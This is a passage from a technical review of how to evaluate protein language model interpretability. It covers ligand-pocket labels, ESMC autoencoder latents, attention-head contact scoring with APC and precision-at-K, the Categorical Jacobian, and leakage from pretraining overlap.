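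The quality score for each transplant is the *local r.m.s.d.*, the root-mean-square distance between matching backbone atoms around the ligand after the second superposition. Hekkelman and colleagues class 65.3% of transplants as high confidence because their local r.m.s.d. is at most 0.92 Å, a limit based on the spread of values among transplants from close relatives. To test the score, they compared transplants with experimental structures of proteins with identical sequences. For ligands of more than one atom, the correlation between the score and the actual error was 0.51, which leaves about three-quarters of the variation in error unexplained. A low local r.m.s.d. means that the two backbones match around the site, but the new protein may still have different side chains there and bind nothing.

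Some of AlphaFill's errors are easy to spot. It put a zinc ion in the wrong place in zinc-finger protein 91, and it gave myoglobin cobalt and nickel ions from engineered dimers with an abnormal fold. The overall r.m.s.d. for those donors was above 20 Å. Even when a zinc ion is in the right site, its distances to the surrounding atoms can be off because AlphaFold predicted the protein without it. Labels that need exact distances to a metal should therefore come from experimental structures.

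*Co-folding* models, such as ESMFold2 from the research organisation Biohub, predict the structure of a protein and its ligand together. *A world model of protein biology* gives an example in which the user supplies the sequence of an enzyme, two strands of DNA and the code for a small molecule, and ESMFold2 returns coordinates for the whole complex. The predicted complex can supply pocket labels when no related protein has a solved structure. But the user has to choose the ligand, and ESMFold2 may place a molecule that the protein never binds. ESMFold2 also takes its main input from the language model ESMC, so its pockets are not independent labels for ESMC's latents.

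Some latents in co-folding models are active on the ligand itself. In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) could not match these latents to concepts because ligands lack the kind of annotations that UniProt provides for residues.

### The ESMC dictionary's binding labels

Biohub (2026) released ESMC in May 2026 with a set of sparse autoencoders. The most studied one reads layer 60 of the 6-billion-parameter model and has 16,384 latents, of which exactly 64 are active on each residue. Each latent comes with a written description and a category. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) counts 2,984 latents, or 18%, in the ligand-binding category. Only the structural motif category is larger, with 3,096.

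A language model wrote these descriptions. Yoo's slides on the ESMC paper, *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, outline the procedure. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 examined the Swiss-Prot proteins on which a latent was most active, together with their secondary structure and functional annotations. They proposed a description, tested it on other proteins and revised it, using several data splits and held-out sets. Testing on held-out proteins guards against descriptions that fit only a few examples. But Swiss-Prot annotations have gaps, and some are inferred from similar sequences, so descriptions tested against them inherit these limitations. The dataset's page, *ESMC SAE Features*, cautions that descriptions may miss nuances of latents with complex meanings or little activity in Swiss-Prot. Hu and colleagues also warn of errors and oversimplifications.

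Latent 2 is in the "ligand-binding" category. Its description refers to flexible, glycine-rich loops at the mouths of active sites, and it is active over stretches of about 15 to 50 residues. If 8 residues in a 40-residue stretch touch the ligand, the latent's precision against a distance label is only 0.20, even though its description is accurate. Latent 0 marks a segment that binds magnesium but is in the "catalytic function" category. The 2,984 "ligand-binding" latents therefore include some that are active well beyond the pocket and exclude some that mark binding residues.

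One active "ligand-binding" latent is weak evidence that a residue lies in a pocket. If these latents were active as often as the others, an average residue would have about 12 of them among its 64 active latents. The dataset gives each latent a threshold above which its description is reliable. An evaluator should apply this threshold after checking whether it refers to raw or normalised activations.

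Hu and colleagues offer indirect support for the labels. They used the latents to sort microbial enzymes into 161 classes and got 78.9% right, against 57.3% for a method that counted three-residue fragments. The description of the latent that best distinguished oxidoreductases mentions binding NAD(P)H, a molecule many of those enzymes use. But the classifier used only the activations, so its accuracy doesn't depend on whether the descriptions are correct.

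The number of binding latents also depends on the size of the dictionary. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* explains that a small dictionary may have one latent for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one may have separate latents for zinc fingers, iron–sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. The structural label has to be as specific as the latent. If zinc sites make up 20% of metal-binding residues, a perfect zinc latent has a recall of 0.20 and an F1 of 0.33 against a label for all metals.

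In *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) add a structural check to this kind of labelling. They match latents to more than 20 annotation sources and generate descriptions, and they also align the regions where a latent is active to see whether those regions have similar shapes. Similar shapes show that the latent is consistent, but not that a ligand binds to those regions. An evaluator could test the ESMC labels directly by scoring the 2,984 latents against ligand distances in PDB entries that the descriptions did not draw on, and comparing them with equally active latents from other categories.

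## Scoring a single attention head

There are two common ways to score an attention head against contact labels. One ranks residue pairs by attention and counts the contacts near the top of the ranking. The other takes every attention weight above a fixed threshold and computes the share that fall on contacts. A head that scores well on one measure can score badly on the other.

### From attention weights to ranked pairs

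The ranking takes five steps:

1. Drop the rows and columns that belong to the start and end markers.
2. Symmetrise the matrix by adding the weights in both directions, F(i, j) = α(i, j) + α(j, i), because a contact has no direction.
3. Subtract the background with the *average product correction* (APC).
4. Mask the pairs below the minimum sequence separation.
5. Sort the remaining pairs by score, counting each pair once.

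Heads often put large weights on the markers. Vig and colleagues exclude these weights, citing evidence from text models that attention to the end marker is a "no-op", where a head puts weight when the pattern it responds to is absent. Without the markers, the attention rows no longer sum to 1. It is safer not to rescale them, because rescaling would give a residue with 95% of its attention on the markers as much influence as a residue with none there.

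APC is defined as

F_APC(i, j) = F(i, j) − F_i × F_j / F,

where F_i is the sum of row i, F_j is the sum of column j, and F is the sum of the whole matrix. The subtracted term is the score a pair would have if it depended only on how much attention each of its residues has overall.

The correction comes from older methods that looked for coevolution in aligned sequences. *Impact of phylogeny on structural contact inference from protein sequence data* explains that it was meant to remove biases due to conservation and shared ancestry, which can raise the scores of pairs that aren't in contact. *Mutual information and variants for protein domain-domain contact prediction* gives the formula with averages instead of sums. The two forms are identical if the averages run over the full matrix, because the factors of L cancel. Leaving out the diagonal multiplies the subtracted term by L/(L − 1),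 a negligible change for most proteins.

Here is an invented head's attention on a six-residue protein, with the markers already removed:

| From \ to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
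| 6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Every residue attends strongly to residue 6. Suppose the true contacts are 1–5 and 2–5, and the minimum separation is 3, which leaves six pairs to rank. The symmetrised score for 1–5 is 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40. The row sums are 1.25, 1.30, 1.00, 0.95, 1.50 and 3.30, and the whole matrix sums to 9.30, so the background for 1–5 is 1.25 × 1.50 / 9.30, or 0.20.

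| Pair | Contact? | Symmetrised score | Background | After APC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Yes | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3–6 | No | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 2–5 | Yes | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 2–6 | No | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| 1–6 | No | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| 1–4 | No | 0.10 | 0.13 | −0.03 |

Before the correction, the top three pairs all involve residue 6 and none is a contact. Afterwards, two of the top three are contacts. Pair 3–6 stays high because residue 3 has little attention elsewhere, which makes its background low.

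APC can matter much less for a real head that already tracks contacts. Thorstenson scored the best head of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 with and without it, and precision moved only from 0.676 to 0.678. He suggests that this model's late layers have little background left to remove. The correction should make more difference to heads that strongly prefer one kind of residue, such as the head that Vig and colleagues show in their slides, which is in layer 1 of TapeBert and attends to proline.

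The slides also show a head that attends to the previous residue and another that attends five positions ahead. Masking nearby pairs removes both patterns. Such patterns are common. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) examined 149 heads that help the ESM-3 model detect repeated segments, and found that 99 attend mainly at fixed offsets and 43 favour certain amino acids. The mask would not remove the pattern of a head with a fixed offset of 30, and APC would barely change that head's scores because its attention is spread evenly over rows and columns.

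### Precision at L, L/2 and L/5

The score for a ranking is the precision among its top K pairs:

P@K = (true contacts among the K highest-ranked pairs) / K.

Because longer proteins have more contacts, evaluators set K to L, L/2 or L/5, where L is the protein's length. For a protein of 200 residues, P@L covers 200 pairs, P@L/2 covers 100 and P@L/5 covers 40. Evaluators usually report the average over proteins, which gives a short protein the same influence as a long one.

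In the six-residue example, P@L/2 is 2/3, and P@L/5, rounded down to one pair, is 1. P@L takes all six available pairs, so it equals the base rate of 1/3 however the head ranks them. Very short proteins have the same problem, because a chain of 30 residues has only 21 long-range pairs, fewer than the 30 that P@L needs.

Rao and colleagues report all three versions for a single ESM-1b head. They chose the head with the largest weight in a regression fitted to 20 proteins, then scored it on 14,842 others:

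| Sequence separation | P@L | P@L/2 | P@L/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 11 | 0.168 | 0.234 | 0.348 |
| 12 to 23 | 0.198 | 0.276 | 0.402 |
| 24 or more | 0.293 | 0.381 | 0.500 |

One head's precision can range from 0.17 to 0.50, depending on the band and on K. Precision rises as K shrinks because the highest-ranked pairs are the most reliable. Part of the difference between bands may come from the number of contacts available, which limits the precision of even a perfect ranking. P@L/5 is better for testing whether a head's strongest links are contacts, and P@L is better for testing how much of the contact map the head covers.

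### The share of strong attention

The threshold measure skips the ranking. For a set of proteins X, a label f(i, j) that is 1 or 0, and a threshold θ, Vig and colleagues compute

p(f) = Σ f(i, j) × 1[α(i, j) > θ] / Σ 1[α(i, j) > θ],

where both sums run over all proteins in X and all ordered pairs of residues, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is the precision of the head's strong weights. With θ = 0.3, a residue can have at most three strong weights, because each row sums to 1.

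For contacts, f(i, j) is 1 if the two residues touch. For binding sites, it is 1 if residue j belongs to a site, regardless of residue i. In the worked example, all six strong weights point to residue 6 and none of these pairs is a contact, so the head's contact score is 0, although its P@L/2 is 2/3. If residue 6 binds a ligand, the head's binding-site score is 1.00, based on that single residue.

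Vig and colleagues also give a version without a threshold, which divides the attention on labelled pairs by the total attention. The example head has 0.75 of its 4.65 units of attention on contacts, or 16%. Four of the 36 ordered pairs are contacts, so the base rate is 11%.

The choice of attention threshold has a large effect on a head's score. *(Re)Discovering Protein Structure and Function Through Language Modeling*, an earlier workshop paper by Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020), reports results for TapeBert's head 12-4, the fourth head in layer 12. With weights below 0.1 removed, 28% of the head's attention fell on contacts, and for weights above 0.9 the share was 76%. The later paper used a threshold of 0.3 and reports 45%. The top-ranked head can change too. For binding sites, it was head 7-1 in the workshop paper and head 11-6 in the later one.

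In one analysis in the workshop paper, Vig and colleagues avoided choosing a threshold by sorting all residue pairs into bins by their attention weight in head 12-4 and computing the share of contacts in each bin. This share rose with the attention weight, with a correlation of 0.97, and was close to it in value, so a weight of 0.6 meant about a 60% chance of contact. For a head like this, raising the threshold raises the score. For head 7-1, the chance that a residue belonged to a binding site rose with its attention weight up to about 0.5 and then levelled off.

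### What the two measures reward

The threshold measure scores how often a head's strong attention is correct, so a head can score well even if its attention is rarely strong. P@L and its variants instead score a fixed number of pairs from every protein.

A head might have five strong weights in each 200-residue protein, on five different long-range pairs, and spread the rest of its attention evenly. If four of the five pairs are contacts, its share of strong attention on contacts is 0.80. P@L/2 covers the top 100 pairs, and the other 95 are effectively random. At a base rate of 1.3% they add about one contact, so P@L/2 is about 0.05. This head would be useful for studying what one component of the model does, but not for predicting a contact map.

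Published results for TapeBert show a similar gap. In its best head, 44.7% of strong attention falls on contacts. When Rao and colleagues combined all the model's heads, long-range precision was only 0.179 at L/5 and 0.112 at L. The two studies used different proteins and separation rules, but their different measures probably explain much of the gap.

The threshold measure also pools strong weights across proteins, so a protein with 200 of them counts a hundred times as much as a protein with two. A high score may therefore reflect only a few proteins or one family. Reporting the number of strong weights and the number of proteins they come from makes this visible.

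Ranking also works for single-residue labels. One option is to score each residue by the average attention it receives from all the others, then compute precision or AUROC. Without selecting heads, this gives modest results for binding sites. *Structural Interpretations of Protein Language Model Representations via Differentiable Graph Partitioning* (2026) tested ESM-2's attention on 465 proteins and found an AUROC of 0.634 and a precision of 0.331 among the top 10% of residues. A linear classifier trained on ESM-2's residue vectors reached 0.885 and 0.758, so the model evidently encodes much more information about binding sites than its raw attention shows.

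### The study that introduced these comparisons

*BERTology Meets Biology* is the founding study of attention heads in protein models. Vig and colleagues presented it at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2021, and it covers five models. For each type of label, the researchers drew 5,000 sequences, truncated the longer ones to 512 residues, and counted attention weights above 0.3. They reported only heads with at least 100 such weights.

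| Model | Heads | Training sequences | Contacts, best head | Binding sites, best head | Binding sites, average head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TapeBert | 144 | 31 million | 44.7% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| ProtBert | 480 | 216 million | 58.5% | 50.7% | 16.0% |
| ProtBert-BFD | 480 | 2.1 billion | 63.2% | 45.6% | 15.1% |
| ProtAlbert | 768 | 216 million | 55.7% | Over 50% in 22 heads | 19.8% |
| ProtXLNet | 480 | 216 million | 44.5% | 15.1% | 6.2% |
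| Base rate | | | 1.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The best contact heads score 34 to 49 times above the base rate. ProtBert and ProtBert-BFD have the same architecture and size, so the larger training set is the most likely reason for ProtBert-BFD's higher contact score, though it did not help with binding sites. ProtAlbert reuses the same parameters in every layer, so several of its 22 heads may be one head counted repeatedly, which makes them weaker evidence. ProtXLNet is the only one of the five models not trained by masking residues, but its architecture also differs, and Vig and colleagues do not determine which difference explains its low binding-site scores.

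The heads that match contacts best are in the deepest layers. Attention to binding sites is common in most layers, and in TapeBert it increases with depth. Attention to helices, strands and turns is spread more evenly over TapeBert's layers. Small classifiers trained on the attention weights of each TapeBert layer could predict contacts mainly from the last one or two layers, while those trained on the residue vectors improved gradually over many layers. A model can therefore have information about contacts in layers before the one where a contact head appears.

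Some heads match several labels at once. TapeBert's head 11-6 has the model's highest binding-site score, but 64% of its strong attention also goes to residues that cells chemically modify after making the protein, which are only 0.8% of all residues. And 83% goes to cysteine, an amino acid that makes up 1.3% of residues, so the head may simply be a cysteine detector. One could test this by comparing its binding-site score with the share of cysteines in binding sites, which could be far above the 4.8% for all residues.

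Vig and colleagues considered whether heads had only memorised particular amino acids. For each pair of amino acids, they measured how similar the heads' attention to the two was, then compared the results with BLOSUM62, a standard table of how readily one amino acid replaces another in evolution. The correlation in TapeBert was 0.73, compared with −0.02 after shuffling the attention weights. This suggests that the heads' attention reflects biochemical similarities between amino acids. However, a head's attention can reflect these similarities without containing any information about the fold.

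### What its checks rule out

Vig and colleagues checked their results in two ways. One was a two-proportion z-test of whether the share of strong attention on a label, p₁, exceeds the share of all pairs with that label, p₀:

z = (p₁ − p₀) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)),

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of strong weights and of all pairs, and p is the share when both groups are combined. Testing many heads makes a false alarm more likely, so they applied the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of heads. For TapeBert, a level of 0.05 becomes 0.05/144, or about 0.0003. The ten best heads in every model passed easily, for both contacts and binding sites.

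A head can pass this test with a weak match. With 100 strong weights and 144 heads, a contact share of roughly 5% would be enough. The test also treats every strong weight as independent, although many may come from the same protein or point to the same residue. The test results suggest that the large scores are unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of a score is more informative than its p-value.

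The other check compares each head with a shuffled version of itself. For every residue, the researchers randomly reordered the attention weights, which kept the number of strong weights but changed which residues received them. They had first tried a model with random parameters and one trained on shuffled sequences, but neither produced any weights above 0.3.

The base rate of the whole dataset can be the wrong baseline for a head's amino acid score. Shuffling the attention weights within each protein still left 9.3% of head 11-6's strong attention on cysteine, seven times the base rate of 1.3%, probably because the head's strong weights come mostly from cysteine-rich proteins. A fair baseline for this head is therefore nearer 9% than 1.3%, though its actual score of 83% is still far higher. Contact scores have a similar problem, since short proteins have higher base rates.

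Shuffling also destroys every pattern in the attention. A head that always attends to cysteine, or to the residue 30 positions ahead, differs from its shuffled version just as a true contact head does. Beating this baseline therefore shows that a head's attention is not random, but doesn't show which pattern it follows.

Vig and colleagues describe their analyses as "purely associative", meaning that they don't show that a head's attention to contacts affects the model's predictions. The review *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025) gives reasons to take this caveat seriously. It cites work on text models in which attention accounted for only 30% of the resulting vectors. In another experiment, researchers removed the dependence of attention on the input, and performance on six benchmarks fell by only 8% on average. To show that a contact head affects the model's predictions,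 one would have to disable it and measure how they change.

### Choosing the best of hundreds of heads

Reporting the best head also inflates its score, because a head can rank first partly by chance on the proteins tested. Suppose a model has 480 heads, each with 100 strong weights that point to random residues. If 4.8% of residues are in binding sites, the average head will score 4.8%, but the best of the 480 will typically score about 12%. This effect is too small to explain scores near 50%, but it could easily make a head look mildly specialised.

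Choosing the highest-scoring head inflates its score even when the candidates are real contact heads. Suppose three heads have the same true P@L/2 of 0.60, and their precision varies between proteins with a standard deviation of 0.15. If their errors are independent, the best of the three will score about 0.64 on average in a test on 10 proteins and 0.61 in a test on 200. Inflation is worst with few proteins, many similar heads or a rare label.

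The head should be chosen on one set of proteins and scored on another, as Rao and colleagues did for ESM-1b. The selection set can be small. Thorstenson used 10 proteins to choose a head from the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, and that head had a P@L/2 of 0.678 on 200 others. Proteins in one set should not be close relatives of proteins in the other, or the second set will partly repeat the first. The threshold, separation band and K should also be chosen on the first set, since trying several and reporting the best has the same effect as trying more heads.

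The families used to select heads need to be fully separate from those used to evaluate them. In *Interpreting Potts and Transformer Protein Models Through the Lens of Simplified Attention*, Bhattacharya, Thomas and colleagues (2022) picked six heads of ProtBert-BFD by their precision on 500 random protein families, then evaluated them on 748 families from the same collection of 15,051. If both sets were random draws, about 25 families would be in both. That is too few to change the average much, and they would be easy to remove.

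Choosing a different best head for each protein is a more serious error, because the protein's own contact map then determines which head is scored. In Thorstenson's data, the head with the best average in the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 was also the best for only 45% of individual proteins, and in ProtT5 for only 27%. He labels the single-head scores "per-protein" in his tables, but in his text he describes choosing one head for all proteins. The text is probably right, since his separate ranking of heads by average precision also peaks at about 0.68. A paper should state which method it used, because a score that uses a different head for each protein does not describe any single head.

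## Combining attention heads and testing on proteins the model has not seen

The best single head usually understates how much contact information a model's attention contains. Other heads may pick up contacts that it misses, and heads that make different mistakes can correct each other. Here two invented heads score four residue pairs:

| Pair | Contact? | Head A | Head B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
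| 1 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 | No | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| 4 | No | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 |

Each head has a precision of 0.5 among its top two pairs, and averaging their scores raises it to 1. Averaging helps here because the heads give high scores to different non-contacts. It would not raise precision if both heads made the same errors.

Rao and colleagues measured this effect in ESM-1b, where P@L/2 for long-range contacts was 0.381 for one head, 0.452 for the average of five and 0.494 for the average of ten. Specialisation probably explains part of the gain. When they fitted a separate readout for each of four ranges of sequence separation, 104 of the 660 heads correlated with contacts in only one range, and just two were among the ten most useful heads in all four.

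### A regression over all the heads

The main method of Rao and colleagues gives every head its own weight. If aₕ(i, j) is the score of head h for a pair, after symmetrising and APC, the predicted probability of a contact is

p(i, j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₀ − Σₕ βₕ aₕ(i, j))).

They fitted the 661 weights on 20 proteins with known structures, without changing the language model. An *L1 penalty*, which grows with the absolute size of each weight, pushed most of the weights to exactly zero, leaving 102 heads in use. On 14,842 other proteins, P@L/2 was 0.533.

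The comparison method was Gremlin, a program that fits a separate coevolution model to each protein's alignment of related sequences. Gremlin scored 0.431 with alignments built from ESM-1b's training sequences and 0.522 with larger alignments. ESM-1b therefore matched a specialised method while using only one sequence at a time.

According to Thorstenson, Bhattacharya and colleagues found an even smaller group of useful heads in ProtBert-BFD, where 6 of 480 carried most of the contact signal. Such counts depend on the method as well as the model. When Thorstenson fitted a regression like the one above to the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, a weak penalty kept 592 of its 660 heads and a strong one kept 54, yet precision differed by only about one percentage point. So 6 or 102 heads can be enough to predict contacts even if many others also track them.

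### When a readout becomes a predictor

A regression fitted to known structures might learn something about contacts that the language model doesn't contain, so its score would partly measure the regression. Rao and colleagues tested this by reducing the supervision. With one training protein, P@L/2 was 0.506, close to the 0.533 they got with 20. They also fitted the weights without any structures, using Gremlin's strongest couplings in 20 alignments as labels, and got 0.513. Both results suggest that the regression mostly locates information already in the attention maps. Training on 20 proteins is still safer than training on one, because the score depends less on which proteins are drawn. Over 100 random draws, P@L had a standard deviation of 8.9 points with one training protein and 0.3 with 20.

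A *bilinear* readout behaves differently. It ignores attention and computes each pair's score from the two residues' vectors:

score(i, j) = (xᵢW₁)·(xⱼW₂) + b.

ESM-1b's vectors have 1,280 numbers each, and Rao and colleagues projected them down to 512, so W₁ and W₂ contain about 1.3 million weights. They compared the two readouts on 15 targets from the 2018 round of CASP, chosen by the organisers as proteins without a known structure to use as a template:

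| Readout | Fitted weights | Training proteins | P@L/2, long-range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 661 | 1 | 0.233 |
| Logistic regression | 661 | 20 | 0.250 |
| Bilinear | 1.3 million | 20 | 0.139 |
| Bilinear | 1.3 million | 14,257 | 0.262 |

When trained on 20 structures, the bilinear readout did worse than the best single head, which scored 0.179. Training it on 700 times as many structures nearly doubled its score, to 0.262. The residue vectors may well encode the contacts, but the readout needs so many labels to find them that its score depends on the training set as well as the language model.

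Two checks help distinguish a measurement from a trained predictor, although there is no sharp line between them. The evaluator can plot precision against the number of training structures, since a readout that only locates information already in the model should level off early. The evaluator can also fit the same readout to a language model with random weights to see how much of the score comes from the labels alone.

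The form of the readout also matters. The logistic regression uses only the heads' scores for the residue pair it is scoring. A deep network given the whole map could learn that contacts between strands form diagonal bands, and fill in the parts of a band that the language model had missed.

### The Categorical Jacobian

Zhang and colleagues use no contact labels. Their Categorical Jacobian measures how mutations change the model's *logits*, the scores it converts into probabilities for the 20 amino acids at each position.

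1. Run the model on the natural sequence and record its L × 20 logits.
2. Replace the residue at position i with amino acid a and run the model again.
3. Subtract the original logits. The difference J(i, a, j, b) is the change in the logit for amino acid b at position j.
4. Repeat for every position and every amino acid.
5. Centre the resulting array by subtracting its averages, and symmetrise it so that the effects of i on j and of j on i count equally.
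6. Reduce the 400 values for each pair of positions to one number, S(i, j) = √(Σₐ Σ_b J(i, a, j, b)²).
7. Apply APC and rank the pairs.

In the earlier coevolution example, residues 30 and 95 had opposite charges. Changing residue 30 from positive to negative should raise the logits for positive amino acids at position 95 and lower those for negative ones. At a position unrelated to residue 30, the logits should barely change.

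The method substitutes each of the 19 other amino acids at every position and runs the natural sequence once, for a total of 5,701 runs for a protein of 300 residues. With the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, Thorstenson measured a median of 30 seconds per protein, compared with 0.05 seconds for reading the attention maps in a single run.

Applying the procedure to a linear coevolution model returns exactly the couplings that the model was built from, so researchers can compare ESM-2 with such models directly. On the 1,431 proteins of Zhang and colleagues, a linear model fitted to each protein's alignment had a P@L/2 of 0.67, compared with 0.80 for the Jacobian of the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2. ESM-2's supervised contact head, which predicts contacts from the attention maps, reached 0.87. The Jacobian therefore misses some contacts that a fitted readout can recover.

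An attention weight shows only that information could move between two residues, whereas the Jacobian shows that one residue affects the model's output at another. But the Jacobian combines the effects of every component, so it can't identify the responsible head or latent by itself. Computing it with an autoencoder's reconstruction in place of one layer tests whether the latents preserve the contacts. The Jacobian may also work less well on other kinds of molecule, since *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* found it noisy on RNA models.

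### Ranking heads on ten proteins

Thorstenson's method needs a few labelled proteins but fits no weights. It ranks all heads by their average P@L/2 on 10 proteins, then takes the plain average of the K best maps:

S(i, j) = (1/K) Σₖ Aₖ(i, j),

where Aₖ is the corrected map of the k-th best head and K is normally 10. On 200 proteins from the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 scored 0.762 with this average, 0.733 with the Jacobian and 0.678 with its best head.

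Using only three labelled proteins, rather than 50, to choose the ten top-ranked heads gave nearly the same set and did not lower precision on other proteins.

Rao and colleagues' regression scored 0.533 on ESM-1b, higher than the 0.494 they got from a plain average of ten heads. Thorstenson writes that they found the average to be better. The regression scored below ESM-1b's ten-head average only on the other models they tested.

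### Overlap with the pretraining data

A masked language model's score on proteins from its pretraining data may be a poor measure of how well it would do on an unfamiliar family, even though pretraining uses no contact labels. Coevolution is a property of families of sequences, so a model trained on a protein and its close relatives may have learned which positions in that family vary together.

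Several studies have found similar effects on other tasks. Hermann, Fiedler and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Data Leakage from Protein LLM Pretraining*, predicted the temperature at which proteins unfold. They compared an ordinary test set with one chosen to avoid similarity to the pretraining data, and found that leakage distorted measured performance by 11.1% on average. Szymborski and Emad, in *A flaw in using pre-trained pLLMs in protein-protein interaction inference models*, found the same problem in predicting which proteins bind each other.

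*Evaluating out of distribution generalization of protein language models* provides the most direct evidence. In this controlled experiment, the researchers pretrained their own models and varied only the overlap between pretraining and test proteins, keeping the architecture, computing budget and later training fixed. Models with more overlap found substantially more of the known domains in the test proteins, but training loss and results on a separate validation set hardly changed. Ordinary training statistics would therefore not reveal this dependence on overlap.

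A *date-based split*, a common precaution, tests a model only on structures released after its training data was collected. This alone is weak protection for a model trained on sequences, because researchers often solve the structure of a protein whose sequence has been public for decades. Thorstenson therefore added a similarity filter, following the protocol of Hermann and colleagues. The candidates came from CAMEO, a continuous benchmark that draws its targets from new PDB releases. The filter compared them with UniRef50, a version of UniProt that groups similar sequences and keeps one representative of each group. ESM-2's training data came from release 2021_04.

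| Step | Proteins left |
|---|---|
| Single-chain targets deposited since 1 September 2022 | 553 |
| No UniRef50 match with at least 50% identity over 80% of the target | 56 |
| At least 75 residues long | 39 |
| After setting aside 10 to choose the heads | 29 |

Filtering by date alone would have kept all 553 targets, about 90% of which had a close match in the sequence database. The right cutoff date also depends on the model. ESMC and AMPLIFY are newer language models, both released in 2024, so their training data may include proteins that were new to ESM-2.

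The filter passes a protein with 35% identity to a training sequence, although the two may share a fold. It also removes some proteins that ESM-2 was not trained on, because Thorstenson searched a 2025 release of UniRef50 instead of the one used in training. He regards this as conservative, and using a 2024 release changed the set by at most two proteins. But most natural proteins with a solved structure have a UniProt entry, and so would match UniRef50. The 56 remaining proteins may therefore include unusually many designed proteins, antibody fragments and other sequences outside UniProt. Such proteins often have little evolutionary history from which to infer contacts.

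### Scores on the filtered proteins

All three readouts of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 scored far lower on the 29 filtered proteins:

| Readout | P@L/2, older benchmark (200 proteins) | P@L/2, filtered set (29 proteins) | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head | 0.678 | 0.396 | 28 |
| Categorical Jacobian | 0.733 | 0.369 | 36 |
| Average of ten heads | 0.762 | 0.459 | 30 |

The ten-head average beat the Jacobian by a statistically significant 9 points on the filtered set. The best single head's lead of 2.7 points over the Jacobian was not significant. In ProtT5, ESM-1b and the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, the average beat the Jacobian by 5.9 to 9.4 points. These results all use the same 29 proteins, so they are not independent confirmations. ProtT5 needed a modified Jacobian, which measures how far each residue's vector moves instead of how its logits change. On ESM-2, the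 two versions gave almost the same scores.

The comparison slightly favours the heads, because they were chosen using contact labels, which the Jacobian does not use. Attention does much worse when the heads are not chosen with labels. Averaging all 660 heads gave 0.163 on the filtered proteins, and averaging those in the last 30% of layers gave 0.303. Fitting weights to the chosen heads adds nothing measurable. A regression trained on 50 proteins scored 0.457, against 0.459 for the plain average.

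### Memorisation or harder proteins

Thorstenson allows that the fall of 30 to 36 points may partly reflect harder proteins, and there are good reasons to think it does. Zhang and colleagues kept only proteins with more than 1,000 aligned sequences, for which coevolution should be easiest to detect, whereas a filter that removes every protein with a close relative tends to leave proteins with fewer. The older set contains proteins of 200 to 600 residues, while the new one includes proteins as short as 75, and short proteins can have too few long-range contacts to fill the top L/2 places. The switch from Cβ to Cα distances might explain about 15 points of the fall, by the earlier estimate.

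A method without pretraining can show how much difficulty matters, because it has nothing to memorise. Rao and colleagues ran both Gremlin and ESM-1b on their main test set and on the 15 CASP targets:

| Method | P@L/2, main test set | P@L/2, CASP targets | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gremlin, larger alignments | 0.522 | 0.234 | 29 |
| ESM-1b, regression | 0.533 | 0.250 | 28 |

The two fell by nearly the same amount, so harder proteins alone can produce a drop of this size. Results from the 2020 round of CASP also suggest this. On 16 of its hardest targets, Thorstenson tested the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 and found a P@L/2 of only 0.166 for the ten-head average and 0.103 for the Jacobian. The contest took place before the release of ESM-2's training data, so the low scores cannot be due to the targets being newer than that data.

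There is also evidence that ESM-2 relies on patterns stored during training. Zhang and colleagues hid most of a protein's sequence and gradually revealed the residues around two segments that touch in the fold. In SusD, a starch-binding protein, the contact head missed the contact between two helices with 13 extra residues revealed on each outer side, and recovered it completely with 14. Many other pairs of segments showed similar jumps. These jumps suggest that the model recognises familiar pairs of motifs, each much smaller than a whole protein.

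Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, tested whether contact prediction depends on familiar sequences by renaming the amino acids. A renaming might turn every leucine in a family into lysine and every lysine into glycine. A coevolution model fitted to the renamed alignment finds the same contacts, because the same positions still vary together. The 650-million-parameter ESM-2, however, kept only 1.5% of its top pairs on average across nine proteins. It kept 65.5% when the swaps stayed within groups of chemically similar amino acids.

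Batra and Keluskar conclude that the model depends on the identities of the amino acids and does not compute contacts from coevolution alone. They also cite Thorstenson's 30-to-36-point fall, but that fall has too many possible causes to be good evidence for this. Their own experiment doesn't rule out stored coevolution either, because ESM-2 receives a single sequence, and renaming its letters stops the model from recognising the family whose statistics it learned. The result for MSA Transformer is more informative. That model reads a whole alignment and could in principle have worked out the contacts from the renamed sequences, but it kept only 14.7% of its top pairs.

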